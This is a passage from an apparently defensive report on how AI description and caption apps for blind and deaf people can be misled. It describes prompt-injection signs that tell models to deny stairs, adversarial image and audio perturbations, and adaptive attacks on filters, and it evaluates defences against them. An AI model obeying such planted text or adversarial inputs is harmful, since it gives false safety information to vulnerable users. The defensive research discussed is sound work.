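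Some people also accept false descriptions when checking them is difficult. A few participants in *Say It My Way* accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing-machine knobs that they couldn't easily check. Participants judged for themselves whether each interaction had succeeded, and they reported that most had. Someone who set the wrong washing programme without finding out would therefore have reported a success.

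Participants were often in a good position to check what the app told them. They reported being in a familiar environment in 88% of interactions and not being in a hurry in 85%. But they were alone in 67%, so they often had no sighted person to ask. The typical everyday interaction contained 10 words from the user and 160 from the app, and one false number is easy to overlook among that many true words.

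Experienced users correct some errors without thinking. Text recognition often confuses "rn" with "m", so one participant in *Misfitting With AI* automatically understands "dot corn" as "dot com". This habit is useful for reading ordinary mail, but it could help a fraudster who registers a web address with "rn" in place of the "m" in a bank's name, because the listener may dismiss the only clue as another reading error.

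People may also blame themselves for mistakes. A participant in Sakib and colleagues' study described the app's mistakes as "garbage in, garbage out", and blamed poor lighting and holding the camera too close or too far away. Be My AI sometimes flags a poor photo, but people often can't tell whether the photo or the model caused the mistake. A victim who assumes they took a bad photo is unlikely to suspect an attacker or report what happened.

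### Harm that people reported in a survey

The largest of these studies is the 2025 survey that Hanuschock and Silverman analysed for the American Foundation for the Blind. It asked users of AI descriptions and captions whether mistakes had hurt or negatively affected them.

| Users | Number who answered yes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions: blind and low-vision | 61 of 290 | 21% |
| Descriptions: sighted, with or without other disabilities | 29 of 332 | 9% |
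| Captions: deaf and hard-of-hearing | 13 of 54 | 24% |
| Captions: hearing, with other disabilities | 57 of 473 | 12% |
| Captions: not disabled | 14 of 315 | 4% |

*The survey report prints 15% for hearing users with other disabilities, but the numbers it gives come to 12%.*

Hanuschock and Silverman suggest that blind people suffer more harm because they cannot check a description by looking, and because they use descriptions for more serious matters, such as money and medicine. More frequent use may also explain part of the gap. About half of the blind and low-vision users relied on descriptions every day, compared with 9% of the sighted users, so they encountered many more errors. The survey counted people who had been hurt and did not measure the number of errors per description.

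The figure for deaf and hard-of-hearing users is imprecise because there were only 54 of them. If they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 37%. For blind and low-vision users, the range would be about 17% to 26%.

Some of the examples were near misses. One person received information from an AI tool that would have led to serious mistakes on a tax form, but checked with a human first. The respondent who was told to chew an ointment now confirms such instructions with a person. The survey's percentages may therefore include people who avoided the worst outcome. They also leave out everyone who never discovered an error, such as someone who took a slightly wrong dose and thought the illness was making them feel worse.

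Although blind people had experienced more harm, 68% of disabled users of descriptions, most of whom were blind or had low vision, rated the descriptions mostly or extremely accurate, compared with 59% of nondisabled users. This could mean that many errors go unnoticed, but frequent users may also have learned which tasks the apps do well.

Two of the caption errors resemble attacks described earlier. One respondent wrote that a single skipped word, an omission an attacker could try to cause, had almost killed their dog. Another saw captions attribute a racial slur to a coworker and found it distressing despite knowing that the coworker had not said it.

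### Absurd errors and believable lies

The interviews suggest that blind people are skilled at checking descriptions, but in the experiments they seem to trust them too much. The findings differ partly because people in an interview can describe only the errors they discovered. The woman who would have shared the skateboard picture, for example, had described a careful routine for checking photos. An interviewer who had not watched her use the descriptions would have heard only about the routine.

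People's general doubts about AI descriptions may also fade when they hear a fluent one. Before Chen and colleagues' experiment, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions at 4.56 out of 7 on average. They then rated the single descriptions they heard at 5.78, even though the researchers had picked difficult pictures.

Participants in the experiments lacked many of the means of checking that people have at home, since they could not touch the person in a tweet or shake the object in a photo. The experiments are therefore a poor guide to how people would react to a false description of their own kitchen. They are more informative about pictures in a message or on a web page, where the user has only the description and the accompanying text. Users may therefore be less likely to question a false description when an attacker sends them a file than when an attacker puts a sticker on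 a can.

A person can detect a false description only if it conflicts with something they can feel, hear or already know. Someone whose electricity bill is normally between $80 and $120 would question a bill described as $900, but not one described as $118. They would probably also miss a false account number for the supplier, because few people know the real one by heart.

The share of ordinary errors that people catch may be a poor guide to how many of an attacker's false statements they would catch, because ordinary errors vary in how believable they are. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which blind people identified about half of the errors made by object-recognition software. Suppose, for illustration, that half of those errors were absurd and people caught 80% of them, but caught only 20% of the believable ones. They would catch 50% overall, but only 20% of the false statements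 from an attacker who was careful to be believable. They would catch more if the attacker was careless or had little control over the model's wording.

Some habits can help people catch false descriptions even when nothing seems odd. Someone who always asks another person to read medicine labels can catch a believable wrong dose as easily as an absurd one, provided the reader is honest and the label is genuine. The respondent with the ointment adopted such a rule only after an obvious error.

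## Technical defences and how they were tested

A developer can try to remove an attack before the model processes it, train a model that is harder to mislead, or compare the outputs of several models. Tests of these defences often show large drops in the attacks' success rates, but most used attacks that were not designed to get past the defence. Some defences also make a model worse at reading text, which is one of the tasks blind people request most.

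### Blurring text that looks like an instruction

In their smart-glasses study, Li and colleagues use a filter that tries to remove only the suspicious text from a picture. They rejected the simpler option of telling the model to ignore all text, because signs often contain information the user needs. A text-recognition program finds each piece of writing, and a small language model scores it from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be a malicious instruction. The software blurs anything that scores above 0.7, then passes the picture on.

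| Model | Stairs denied | Wrong exit | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5% → 11.5% | 0% in both | 34.6% → 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.5% → 23.0% | 0% in both | 30.7% → 11.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.4% → 7.6% | 23.0% → 0% | 100% → 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% → 15.3% | 100% → 11.5% | 100% → 15.3% |

*Success rates of printed signs without the filter and with it.*

These reductions are large, but the tests were small. If each rate comes from about 26 photos, GPT-4o's 11.5% represents three photos, and the true rate could be from 4% to 29%. Even at 11.5%, roughly one malicious sign in nine would still produce the false answer that there were no stairs.

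The success rate also doesn't show whether users got the right answer. On the exit task, a filter that blurred every sign, including the genuine one, would score perfectly but leave a blind person with no directions. Li and colleagues say the filter has a limited effect on normal use, but give no figures for genuine signs.

They also tried a defence inside the model. It compares the image encoder's numbers for the original photo with those for the blurred copy. Where the two differ unusually, it moves the original's numbers towards the copy's instead of discarding that part of the picture. On the exit task, this lowered the attack success rate from 34.6% to 7.6% on a Llama model and from 3.8% to 0% on a small Qwen model.

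The second of those results probably represents a single photo. On both models, the blurring filter alone produced the same figures, so the experiment gives no evidence that the internal defence adds anything. The internal defence needs the filter's blurred copy, so it would probably miss any text the filter missed. It also requires access to the model's internals, which an app that sends photos to another company's model doesn't have. Li and colleagues describe both defences as prototypes.

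### Training an image encoder to resist perturbations

Blurring text does nothing against a faint perturbation. For that, developers can use adversarial training, in which a computer attacks the model repeatedly and adjusts its weights so that the attacks stop working. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to CLIP, the image encoder used in LLaVA and many other vision-language models. They looked for a new encoder, v, that solves this problem:

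minimise Σ max ‖ v(x + δ) − v₀(x) ‖², with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here v₀ is the original encoder and x is an ordinary picture. The inner step, "max", finds the perturbation δ that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original's. The outer step adjusts the new encoder to reduce that difference. Its output for unaltered pictures also stays close to the original's, so a developer can swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the rest of the model. The training took about 0.2% of the computing used to create CLIP.

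The researchers then tried to make LLaVA write six chosen sentences, using 25 pictures for each and changing no colour value by more than 4 out of 255. All 150 attacks succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the new one.

But the new encoder also made LLaVA worse at ordinary tasks. On a test of questions about text in photographs, its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 37.1% to 27.6%. Its score on a test of recognising which objects were in a picture fell from 84.5 to 76.3 out of 100. A blind person would get these extra mistakes in everyday use, even without an attack.

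An encoder trained against weaker perturbations, of up to 2 out of 255, kept more of its reading ability, at 31.9%, and 2% of the targeted attacks succeeded against it. Developers therefore have some choice in how much accuracy to give up.

According to Schlarmann and colleagues, the new encoder made stealthy attacks of this kind impossible. Malik, Naseer and Khan retrained the encoder for larger pictures in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), and found that targeted attacks again largely succeeded when colour values could change by up to 8 out of 255. They got better results with encoders that had been trained under attack from the start, on huge collections of images and text. The table shows LLaVA's results on 500 pictures per test under the strongest untargeted attack, with the same limit of 8.

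| Encoder | Description score, unaltered | Description score, attacked | Text questions correct, unaltered | Text questions correct, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 121.3 | 1.6 | 42.9% | 0% |
| Schlarmann and colleagues' method | 108.7 | 17.9 | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Large-scale training, same size as CLIP | 120.3 | 53.1 | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| Large-scale training, larger encoder | 122.7 | 57.2 | 42.3% | 17.8% |

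*The description score measures similarity to descriptions written by people and can exceed 100.*

The larger encoder almost eliminated the loss of performance on ordinary pictures, although some of that gain may come from its size. But attacks still more than halved the number of questions about text in pictures that it answered correctly. The defence works much better against an attacker who wants to produce a particular false sentence than against one who only wants to stop a person from reading a letter.

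Testing a model on blind people's own photos may not reveal that a defence has made it worse at reading text. With Schlarmann and colleagues' method, LLaVA's accuracy on the text test fell by 12 percentage points, but its score on VizWiz, a benchmark of such photos, was 43.7%, compared with 43.6% with the original encoder. Developers should therefore test text reading separately.

Malik and colleagues also applied adversarial training to the rest of LLaVA. When they started from the same-size encoder in the table, average accuracy rose from 25.9% to 30.2% on attacked questions and fell from 51.9% to 49.4% on unaltered ones. When they started from the original CLIP encoder, the average description score for ordinary photos fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model gained no protection from the strongest attack. Developers therefore cannot simply add adversarial training to an existing model.

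All these tests limited the attacker to small changes, but someone attacking a blind person who is alone could make larger ones. Schlarmann and colleagues tested larger changes in an experiment that altered pictures to make LLaVA comply with 40 harmful requests. Their encoder gave less protection as the changes grew, but it still gave some. With it, LLaVA complied with 13 requests when the picture was unaltered, 15 when colours could change by up to 16 out of 255, and 23 when they could change by up to 64. With the original encoder, LLaVA complied with 36 at the limit of 64.

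An older training method tied the encoder to a fixed list of object categories, which made it worse at handling anything outside that list. *Robust CLIP* avoids this by training on images without labels or other text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) instead uses better text to guide the training. Encoders of this kind should not be expected to stop a malicious sign, because even if they help the model read the sign correctly, the model can still follow the sign's instructions.

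### Adding noise

Retraining is expensive, whereas an app can add random noise to a picture instantly. Noise can disrupt the precise pattern of a perturbation while leaving the objects in the picture recognisable. When Malik and colleagues added noise to attacked pictures before LLaVA processed them, LLaVA's scores rose from near zero to about those of models with specially trained encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures. Telling the model that the picture might be manipulated made almost no difference.

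The researchers also tried an attack that accounted for the noise by averaging over many noisy copies, much as CAPatch averages over distances and angles. The noise still helped considerably, but they acknowledge that this protection does not hold against an attacker with full access who adapts to every detail of the defence. An app that runs an open model on a phone gives an attacker much of that access.

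Noise can also reveal an attack. Islam, Salman and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Path Manipulations via Exploitation of Representation Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language Navigation Systems*, compared CLIP's numbers for a picture with and without a tiny amount of added noise:

s(x) = difference between v(x + noise) and v(x)

An altered picture tends to produce a larger s because the attack leaves it in a state where small changes have large effects. The detector raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold. In a test on 278 locations in a robot's map, each with a front and a back view, the detector was right 96.3% of the time. This figure and the other score that Islam and colleagues report imply that it missed about 7% of altered locations and raised false alarms for at most 1% of the others.

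The researchers tested only digital files and say the best noise level may differ for other collections of pictures. They also did not test the detector against an attacker who tries to keep s low. In a description app, shrinking and compressing the photo might change the signal the detector relies on.

These methods are much less promising against physical attacks. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks*, collected results for a road patch that misleads a car's lane-keeping system. The patch reduced the system's accuracy to 2.5%, and compression, blur, noise or fewer colours raised it only to about 3%. In the researchers' own tests of shadows cast on traffic signs, JPEG compression made two recognition models less accurate than they were with no defence. Attackers already have to design physical attacks that work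 when captured by a camera, so a little more noise or compression has little effect.

Adversarial training helped more against the shadows, raising the two models' accuracy on attacked signs from 56% to 69% and from 23% to 60%. But their accuracy on ordinary signs fell from about 95% to 74% and from 96% to 68%, which is too low for an assistive product.

### Defences that come with a guarantee

For some attacks, a developer can prove that no change below a certain size would alter the answer. In randomised smoothing, the model classifies many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and the most common answer wins. If that answer has probability p on a noisy copy, no change smaller than R can alter the result:

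R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With σ at a quarter of the colour range and p at 90%, R is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. R is the largest total change the guarantee covers, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to individual colour values. Changing every value in a 384 by 384 pixel picture by 8 out of 255 gives a total of about 21, roughly 65 times R. The guarantee would not cover the attacks in the table above, and noise at a quarter of the colour range would make small print unreadable.

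Other methods protect against patches by covering one region of the picture at a time and running the model on each version. If the model gives the same answer every time, a patch small enough to fit under one of the covers cannot have caused that answer, because at least one version did not contain the patch.

Comparing the model's answers as different parts of the image are covered suits a question such as whether the picture shows a bus. It suits reading the total on a bill much less, because the total appears in only one place and one of the covers will hide it. The answers would then disagree even for a bill nobody has tampered with. Long descriptions may also differ without tampering, since the model may word them differently each time. Guarantees of this kind were developed mainly for models that choose from a fixed list of categories, and extending them to free text is not straightforward.

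### Checking captions

Software can add noise to speech too, or compress it, before transcribing it. Carlini and Wagner found that this defeats a faint perturbation, but the attacker can respond with a slightly louder one.

Abdullah and colleagues had the opposite goal with their audio CAPTCHAs, which were meant to keep confusing software despite such defences. They added random noise while generating the audio so that any noise added later would have less effect. They also weakened the strongest frequencies in a way that confuses software but leaves speech clear to people. Someone attacking captions could adapt in the same way.

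Abdullah and colleagues made sounds with such a distinctive profile that a speech-recognition service could identify more than 99.9% of them. They wanted services to notice when someone was using speech recognition to break CAPTCHAs. An attacker would try to avoid leaving such a profile, so the result is limited evidence that services could detect malicious sounds.

Another defence checks whether transcripts of the same audio agree. Software can transcribe the first half of a recording separately and compare the result with the first half of the full transcript. A perturbation computed for the whole recording may not work on part of it, in which case the two versions would differ. But live captions often change as more sound arrives, so a difference may only be a routine correction.

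Software can also look for attacks by comparing the transcripts from two speech-recognition models, since many attacks work on only one. But the models also disagree on audio that no one has tampered with. If each model gets 2% of words wrong and their errors are independent, they would disagree somewhere in a 12-word sentence about 38% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁴). If the software compared only two important words in each sentence, such as a number and a "not", the rate would fall to about 8%. Running a second model would also use more battery and might delay the captions.

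Agreement between the two models is not proof either, because a sound like those in the CAPTCHAs might mislead both. But an attacker should find it much harder to make two unknown models write the same false sentence than to make them write nothing. There is little direct evidence on how well any of these checks would work on captions that deaf people read.

### Training models to rank instructions

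Instead of relying on a filter to recognise malicious text, developers could train a model not to obey instructions that appear in a picture. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) introduced training data meant to teach models which instructions to trust. According to The Decoder's summary, the system's rules come first, followed by the developer, the user and then material from tools. Training GPT-5 Mini on this data raised its average score on 16 tests of conflicting instructions from 84.1% to 94.1%.

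When a blind person asks a model about a staircase, the model should give the text of a sign on the wall the same priority as tool output, below the person's question. It should still report the sign's text, because the information may be useful, but it shouldn't follow any instructions written there.

*Seeing Through Conflicts* (2026) extends this training to vision-language models. Training with pictures, or with a mixture of pictures and text, generally produced the largest gains, so developers cannot assume that text-only training will carry over to pictures. But the experiments concerned users who put harmful requests in pictures to get past a model's safety rules. In those cases the model only had to treat text in a picture like any other request from the user, whereas it should give a sign put up by a stranger less authority than a user's request.

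*Render Before Reading* (2026) found that a vision-language model was between 2 and 300 times less likely to follow instructions in an image than the same instructions supplied as text, even though it could read the image perfectly. This is probably because models learn to follow instructions almost entirely from text examples. The paper proposes turning untrusted text into an image before the model processes it, which might help protect an AI browser that summarises web pages.

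That conversion doesn't help a camera app, since the sign is already part of an image. Doing the reverse could remove some protection. An app that extracts the text from a photo and pastes it into the model's instructions puts a stranger's words where the model is most likely to follow them. The filter from the smart-glasses study does something similar, because its scoring model receives the suspicious text as text, so an attacker might try to mislead the scoring model itself.

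According to *Walking the Embedding Space* (2026), many of the defences that developers deploy against prompt injection, such as programs that detect instructions or unusual wording, check the text input but not the pixels of an accompanying image.

Developers have published little that would help an assistive-technology company compare how well models resist instructions planted in images. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for instructions sent directly in a chat and higher ones for instructions that arrive through tools and outside content. A photographed sign is closer to outside content, but neither rate covers instructions on signs. As of early October 2026, no major developer appears to have published a figure for instructions that reach a model through a camera.

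### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

For most of the encouraging results above, the researchers had prepared the attacks without considering the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that every proposed defence should also be tested against an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the finished defence. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker is allowed to adapt the attack again.

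Li and colleagues tested the smart-glasses filter on signs chosen for how well they misled the models, without regard to how the filter would score them. Anyone can download the language model that does the scoring, so an attacker could use it to discard every wording that scores above 0.7 and print the most effective of the rest. This would probably raise the success rate for GPT-4o above 11.5%, but nobody can tell by how much without running the test.

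Averaging results across attacks can also hide a weakness. Suppose one attack defeats a defence on 40% of pictures and another defeats it on a different 40%. The average success rate is 40%, but an attacker who can try both will succeed on 80%. *Obfuscated Gradients* therefore recommends scoring each picture by the attack that works best on it.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) says that stopping an attacker who doesn't know about the defence "is not hard", and that testing against such an attacker is useful only as a basic check. According to the paper, an adaptive attack that does no better than an ordinary one is also a warning sign, because the researchers have probably not attacked hard enough.

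MohajerAnsari and colleagues claim that vision-language models are "inherently" robust, but the shadows, road patches and vehicle paint in their tests had been designed to mislead other kinds of model. After training for driving tasks, their vision-language models lost less than 8% of their accuracy under attack on average, while older models lost 33% to 74%. This shows that those attacks transfer poorly, but not how the new models would do against attacks computed for them. Researchers have computed very successful attacks on similar models.

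The same problem affects defences against prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that many academic evaluations use attacks that don't adapt, while a resourceful attacker would adjust to whatever defence a product uses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) tested a range of published defences for language models with attacks tailored to each one. These attacks got past most of the defences, including some that had seemed almost perfect in their original tests.

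A weak defence can still be useful. A prankster who copies a sign from the internet will not adapt it to a particular app, and a filter might stop most such signs. Developers can reasonably use results from fixed attacks to estimate protection against careless attackers, but those results are a much less reliable guide to protection against a fraudster who can buy the same app and practise on it.

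### Honest signs and false alarms

In a product for blind people, a filter that looks for instructions can't simply block them all, because genuine signs and labels often give instructions that users need described, such as "Do not use lift in case of fire", "Take with food", "Use other door" and "Press button and wait". The filter has to distinguish instructions meant for people from those meant for an AI system, and an attacker can make the second kind look like the first.

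A filter meant to prevent false descriptions can cause one if it blurs a genuine sign. The vision-language model may replace the blurred text with a plausible guess, so it could report the wrong dose of a medicine.

Even a good filter would raise many false alarms, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose that 1 image in 10,000 contains an attack, and that a filter catches 90% of attacks but blurs something in 2% of harmless images. Out of 100,000 images, 10 would contain an attack. The filter would catch nine of them and wrongly blur something in about 2,000 harmless images, so only about 1 alarm in 220 would be genuine.

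Someone who sends the app ten images a day would lose legitimate text about 73 times a year and encounter an attack about once every three years. For half of its alarms to be correct, the filter could blur only about 1 legitimate image in 11,000.

The false alarms would also fall on images containing text, where they do the most harm. If a fifth of the images contained text, all 2,000 false alarms would come from those 20,000 images. The filter would damage 10% of the images of signs, labels and letters that people asked about, although its overall false-alarm rate would still be 2%.

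The same reasoning applies to a robust image encoder. In *Robust CLIP*, reading accuracy drops from 37.1% to 27.6%, which means 9,500 extra wrong answers per 100,000 questions about text. If 1 in 10,000 of those questions involved an attack, the encoder would stop at most 10 attacks. The larger encoder that Malik and colleagues tested would add about 600 wrong answers, still many more than the attacks it could prevent.

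These figures depend heavily on how often attacks happen, which varies from person to person, and nobody knows the true rate. If a determined harasser targets someone and 1 image in 100 contains an attack, the same filter would catch 900 attacks in 100,000 images and wrongly blur 1,980 others. Nearly a third of its alarms would be genuine, and that person might well want the filter switched on.

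## What developers can build into the product

Filters and robust encoders stop some attacks, but other malicious signs, files and sounds will still mislead the model. Developers can limit the harm by helping users catch false statements or making users less likely to act on them. Researchers have tested few of these measures against attacks, so much of the evidence comes from ordinary errors.

### Keeping a sign's text apart from the answer

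Developers can make an app say when its information comes from a sign. For example, if someone puts up a false notice by a staircase saying that the floor ahead is level, an app that answers "The floor is level" presents the claim as fact. The answer "A sign reads: level floor" lets the user consider who put the sign there. This adds a few words but preserves information from genuine signs, which blurring can remove. Li and colleagues didn't count exit directions as successful attacks when the answer attributed them to a sign, but it's unclear how many blind people would treat such wording as a warning.

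A developer can give the model a standing instruction to attribute text to its source in the photo, but a model that follows instructions on a sign may also disregard the developer's. A stronger design would process the photo twice. One pass reads all the text aloud as a quotation. The other covers all the text before asking the model about steps and obstacles, so the sign can't influence that judgement. The app doesn't have to decide which signs are malicious, but it must give both results together, because a genuine "Danger: open shaft" sign is essential safety information.

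AIDEN, the research app described earlier, already offers text reading, description and object finding as separate functions. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues note that people otherwise have to switch between apps for these tasks. In their pilot study, 28 visually impaired people were largely satisfied with AIDEN, but the researchers didn't test it against attacks.

### Asking for another photo

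Asking the same model about the same photo again is a poor check, because the model can repeat a wrong answer and make it more convincing. In *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance for People with Blindness*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) put each question to several older models 100 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted four or six chairs correctly every time, but it was wrong every time about some scenes with three or five.

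A new photo gives the model different evidence, but how much it helps depends on how the user moves. In the smart-glasses tests, turning 45 degrees to the side lowered the attack's success rate against Qwen3-VL-235B only from 61% to 52%, while moving back from one metre to 2.5 metres more than halved it. Stepping back may therefore help more than turning. It also takes the user away from a possible drop ahead, but it makes small print harder to read.

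Because extra photos take time, an app should ask for another one only when the answer matters, and explain exactly what to change. Robinson (2026) describes a blind man who photographed his sausages about four times to find out whether they were cooked, when he wanted one useful piece of advice. Participants in a diary study by Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, wanted specific instructions, such as to keep the phone still or turn an upside-down receipt.

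People reading captions can check them by asking the speaker to repeat a sentence or type a number. An app could highlight numbers and words such as "not" so that readers know what to confirm.

### Consulting a second model

Suppose that a sign misleads each of two models in 30% of photos. If they fail independently, it misleads both in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of photos. If they fail on exactly the same photos, it misleads both in 30%, and the second model adds nothing. The general formula is:

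P(both) = p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

Here p is each model's failure rate and ρ is the correlation between their failures. When ρ is 0.5, both models fail in 19.5% of photos. If the failures are independent, the models disagree in 42% of photos, so the app can detect that something is wrong but not which model is right.

The smart-glasses results suggest that different models can often fail on the same photos. The text about stairs caused GPT-4o to fail on 61.5% of photos and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 88.4%. If both received the same photos, they must have both failed on at least 49.9% of them, because the two percentages add up to 149.9. Seven of the 12 models wrongly reported no stairs in more than 60% of photos.

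GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash would have made a much better pair, because Gemini 3 Flash never denied the stairs and GPT-4o never gave the wrong exit. But a developer could have learned this only by testing those particular signs, and an attacker can write different signs.

Different models also make many of the same ordinary errors. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) found that 17 vision-language models from eight families provided only as much independent evidence as 2.5 to 3.6 separate models. A developer should therefore choose the second model from a different family. Even this may help less as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes as each other. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three independently trained models gave the same confident wrong answer.

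Using a second model also costs money, adds delay and may mean sending the user's photo to another company. The app should report a disagreement between the models in one sentence, because most participants in Chen and colleagues' experiment found a full list of descriptions too much to process.

### Declining to answer

When a photo doesn't contain the answer, a model should decline instead of guessing. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested 11 models on ordinary photos with answerable and unanswerable questions. The eight open models declined only 11.4% of the unanswerable questions on average, and the three closed models declined 16.3%. When the researchers explicitly asked whether the photo contained enough information, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable questions and the closed models recognised 94.9%.

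An app could ask the model this before every answer, but users would lose many correct answers. The table applies the closed models' rates to 1,000 questions, assuming 100 are unanswerable.

| | Model answers directly | App first asks whether the photo is sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions declined | 16 | 95 |
| Unanswerable questions answered anyway | 84 | 5 |
| Answerable questions answered | 882 | 616 |
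| Answerable questions declined | 18 | 284 |

The check would prevent 79 guesses but block 266 more questions that the model could have attempted. He and Chen had removed questions whose wording gave away whether they were answerable, so the models might do better in everyday use.

In *OneScene-Bench* (2026), three of four models attempted all 1,300 questions when given no image. The fourth, a large version of Gemma 4, refused 593 of 600 questions about consistency and spatial reasoning, but only 21 of 700 about counting. Developers should therefore test each kind of question users ask separately, to see whether the model declines to answer when the image is missing.

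Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, tested models on videos that blind and low-vision people had recorded. Seven open models scored only 7.7% to 17.7% on questions about items that weren't in the videos. Telling the models to express uncertainty either helped only modestly or made them express uncertainty about valid questions too.

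Training seems more promising than instructions. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, paired each question with the correct image, a blank image and two kinds of wrong image, and trained ten models to answer only when the image was correct. The models gave unsupported answers to 45–88% of questions with a blank or wrong image before training, and 3–18% afterwards. But across four training runs of one model, the trained versions also refused 3.5–25% of questions with the correct image.

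A malicious sign could still mislead a model that always declines to answer when evidence is missing, because the sign supplies clear but false evidence. When a user asks about stairs, the app should require a clear view of the floor and not accept text as a substitute.

An app can also express doubt without refusing to answer. The assistant built for *Sighted by Default* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives information it rates as reliable, hedges less certain information if it is important, and omits the rest. Omitting a possible staircase could be dangerous, so hazards need a different rule. A successful attack can raise the model's confidence in a false answer. *Believing without Seeing* (2025) also warns that users may rely too much on quality scores.

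### Medicines, money and road crossings

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app based on GPT-4o for two weeks. It gave false information in answer to 22.2% of 549 answerable questions, and to 34.6% of the 156 questions that involved reading text or graphics. Some errors were small, such as giving 100 milligrams instead of 200 for a medicine label. The app often refused to read text that it classified as sensitive, but guessed at unreadable text.

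Participants used the app for medicines and allergens even though companies warn against relying on such tools for serious decisions. A developer can respond with stricter checks for these tasks:

- For a medicine, the app can compare the barcode and label with the user's prescription list, and send any mismatch to a pharmacist.
- For a payment, it can compare the account number with one the user has saved, and never replace the saved number on the strength of a photo.
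- At a road, it can describe the crossing and any visible traffic, but never tell the user to go.

These checks need setting up, and they fail if the trusted record is wrong. They also help only if the app recognises the task, which may be hard when someone photographs a bottle and asks only "How many?"

When the checks are inconclusive, the app can offer to pass the photo, question and answer to a person. A Be My Eyes volunteer can ask the user to turn the bottle or move the camera. For captions, a professional captioner could join the call.

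Human help can be slow, and some people don't want a stranger to read their bank statement, so users should be able to choose a volunteer, a professional or a trusted contact. Any of these helpers can still lie or be misled by a forged label.

### Limiting actions without removing accessibility labels

An assistant that can send messages or make payments needs further limits. The app can track whether the model has processed outside material, such as a photo, a page or a meeting caption. Once it has, the app can require the user to confirm any action that is hard to undo.

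The app should use ordinary code to write confirmation requests, filling in details such as the actual recipient and amount of a payment, so that a manipulated model can't control the wording. The screen reader should read each request in full. People may approve frequent requests out of habit, so the app should ask for confirmation only before consequential actions, including saving an AI description as a photo's permanent label.

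Before the model processes a web page, some developers may also want to delete any text that sighted people can't see. This would stop instructions written in white on a white background, but it would also remove information that blind people need. Alt text is normally invisible, and web designers often place extra explanations off-screen for screen readers. Only the hidden label may identify a bin icon as "Delete message", and without it an AI browser might ignore the button or guess what it does.

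The app can avoid some of this damage by leaving the page unchanged, so the screen reader still receives every label. In the separate copy that goes to the model, the app can mark hidden text as untrusted and use button labels only to identify the buttons. An attacker can still put an instruction in alt text, so the limits on actions remain necessary. Developers should test these filters with screen-reader users, since a sighted tester may not notice missing labels.

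### Controlling model updates and investigating reports

A developer can protect a model file by computing a short fingerprint of it and signing the fingerprint with a secret key. The user's device checks the signature before loading the model. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint, so someone who replaces the file would need the key to pass the check. This requires no effort from the user, but it doesn't detect backdoors that were already in the model when the developer signed it.

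Pinning a model means the app keeps using one version until the developer approves another. The developer can then repeat the same tests on malicious signs, small print and captions before changing models. Pinning also delays improvements, so urgent fixes need a faster route. If another company hosts the model, the developer may be able to choose a version but usually can't inspect the model file.

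When a user suspects a false answer, one command should save the original image or recent audio, the question, the answer and the model version. Blind users should be able to find the command with a screen reader, and deaf users should be able to follow up on a report without a phone call. The app should ask before sending anything, because the evidence may include private papers or other people's voices.

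In the earlier illustrative estimate, one attack in 500 became public, partly because only one in five victims who suspected an attack kept the evidence. If an easy reporting tool raised that to four in five, one attack in 125 would become public. The tool wouldn't help people who never suspected an attack.

### A request on smart glasses: "Is it safe to walk ahead?"

Li and colleagues introduce their paper with this question from a visually impaired person. Suppose that the person is standing near the top of a staircase, beside a notice telling AI systems to report a level floor. An app with all these measures could respond as follows:

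1. It immediately asks the user to wait, so that silence doesn't sound like approval.
2. It covers all text in the photo, checks the floor and reports possible steps going down.
3. It reads the notice separately and explains that the text conflicts with the view of the floor.
4. It asks for another photo from further back, if the user knows that the ground behind is clear.
5. It sends both photos to a model from another family. If either model finds steps, it reports possible steps.
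6. If neither model finds steps, it still doesn't answer "yes". It reports that it sees no steps but can't establish that the route is safe, and suggests checking with a cane.
7. It offers a call to a volunteer, blocks any action the notice requests and lets the user report the notice.

Both models could still miss the steps, and the rule in step 5 increases false alarms. If each model reports steps that aren't there in 5% of photos, the app could make that mistake in up to 10%.

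Some attacks could still succeed. A patch computed to fool both models might hide the steps without using any text. An attacker could write a false "Step-free route" sign instead of instructions to AI systems, and a user might believe the sign when the app quotes it accurately. The camera may miss a ledge, and a volunteer may not answer in time. A white cane is valuable because no sign or patch can change what it touches, although it may miss an obstacle at head height.

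### Balancing safety and independence

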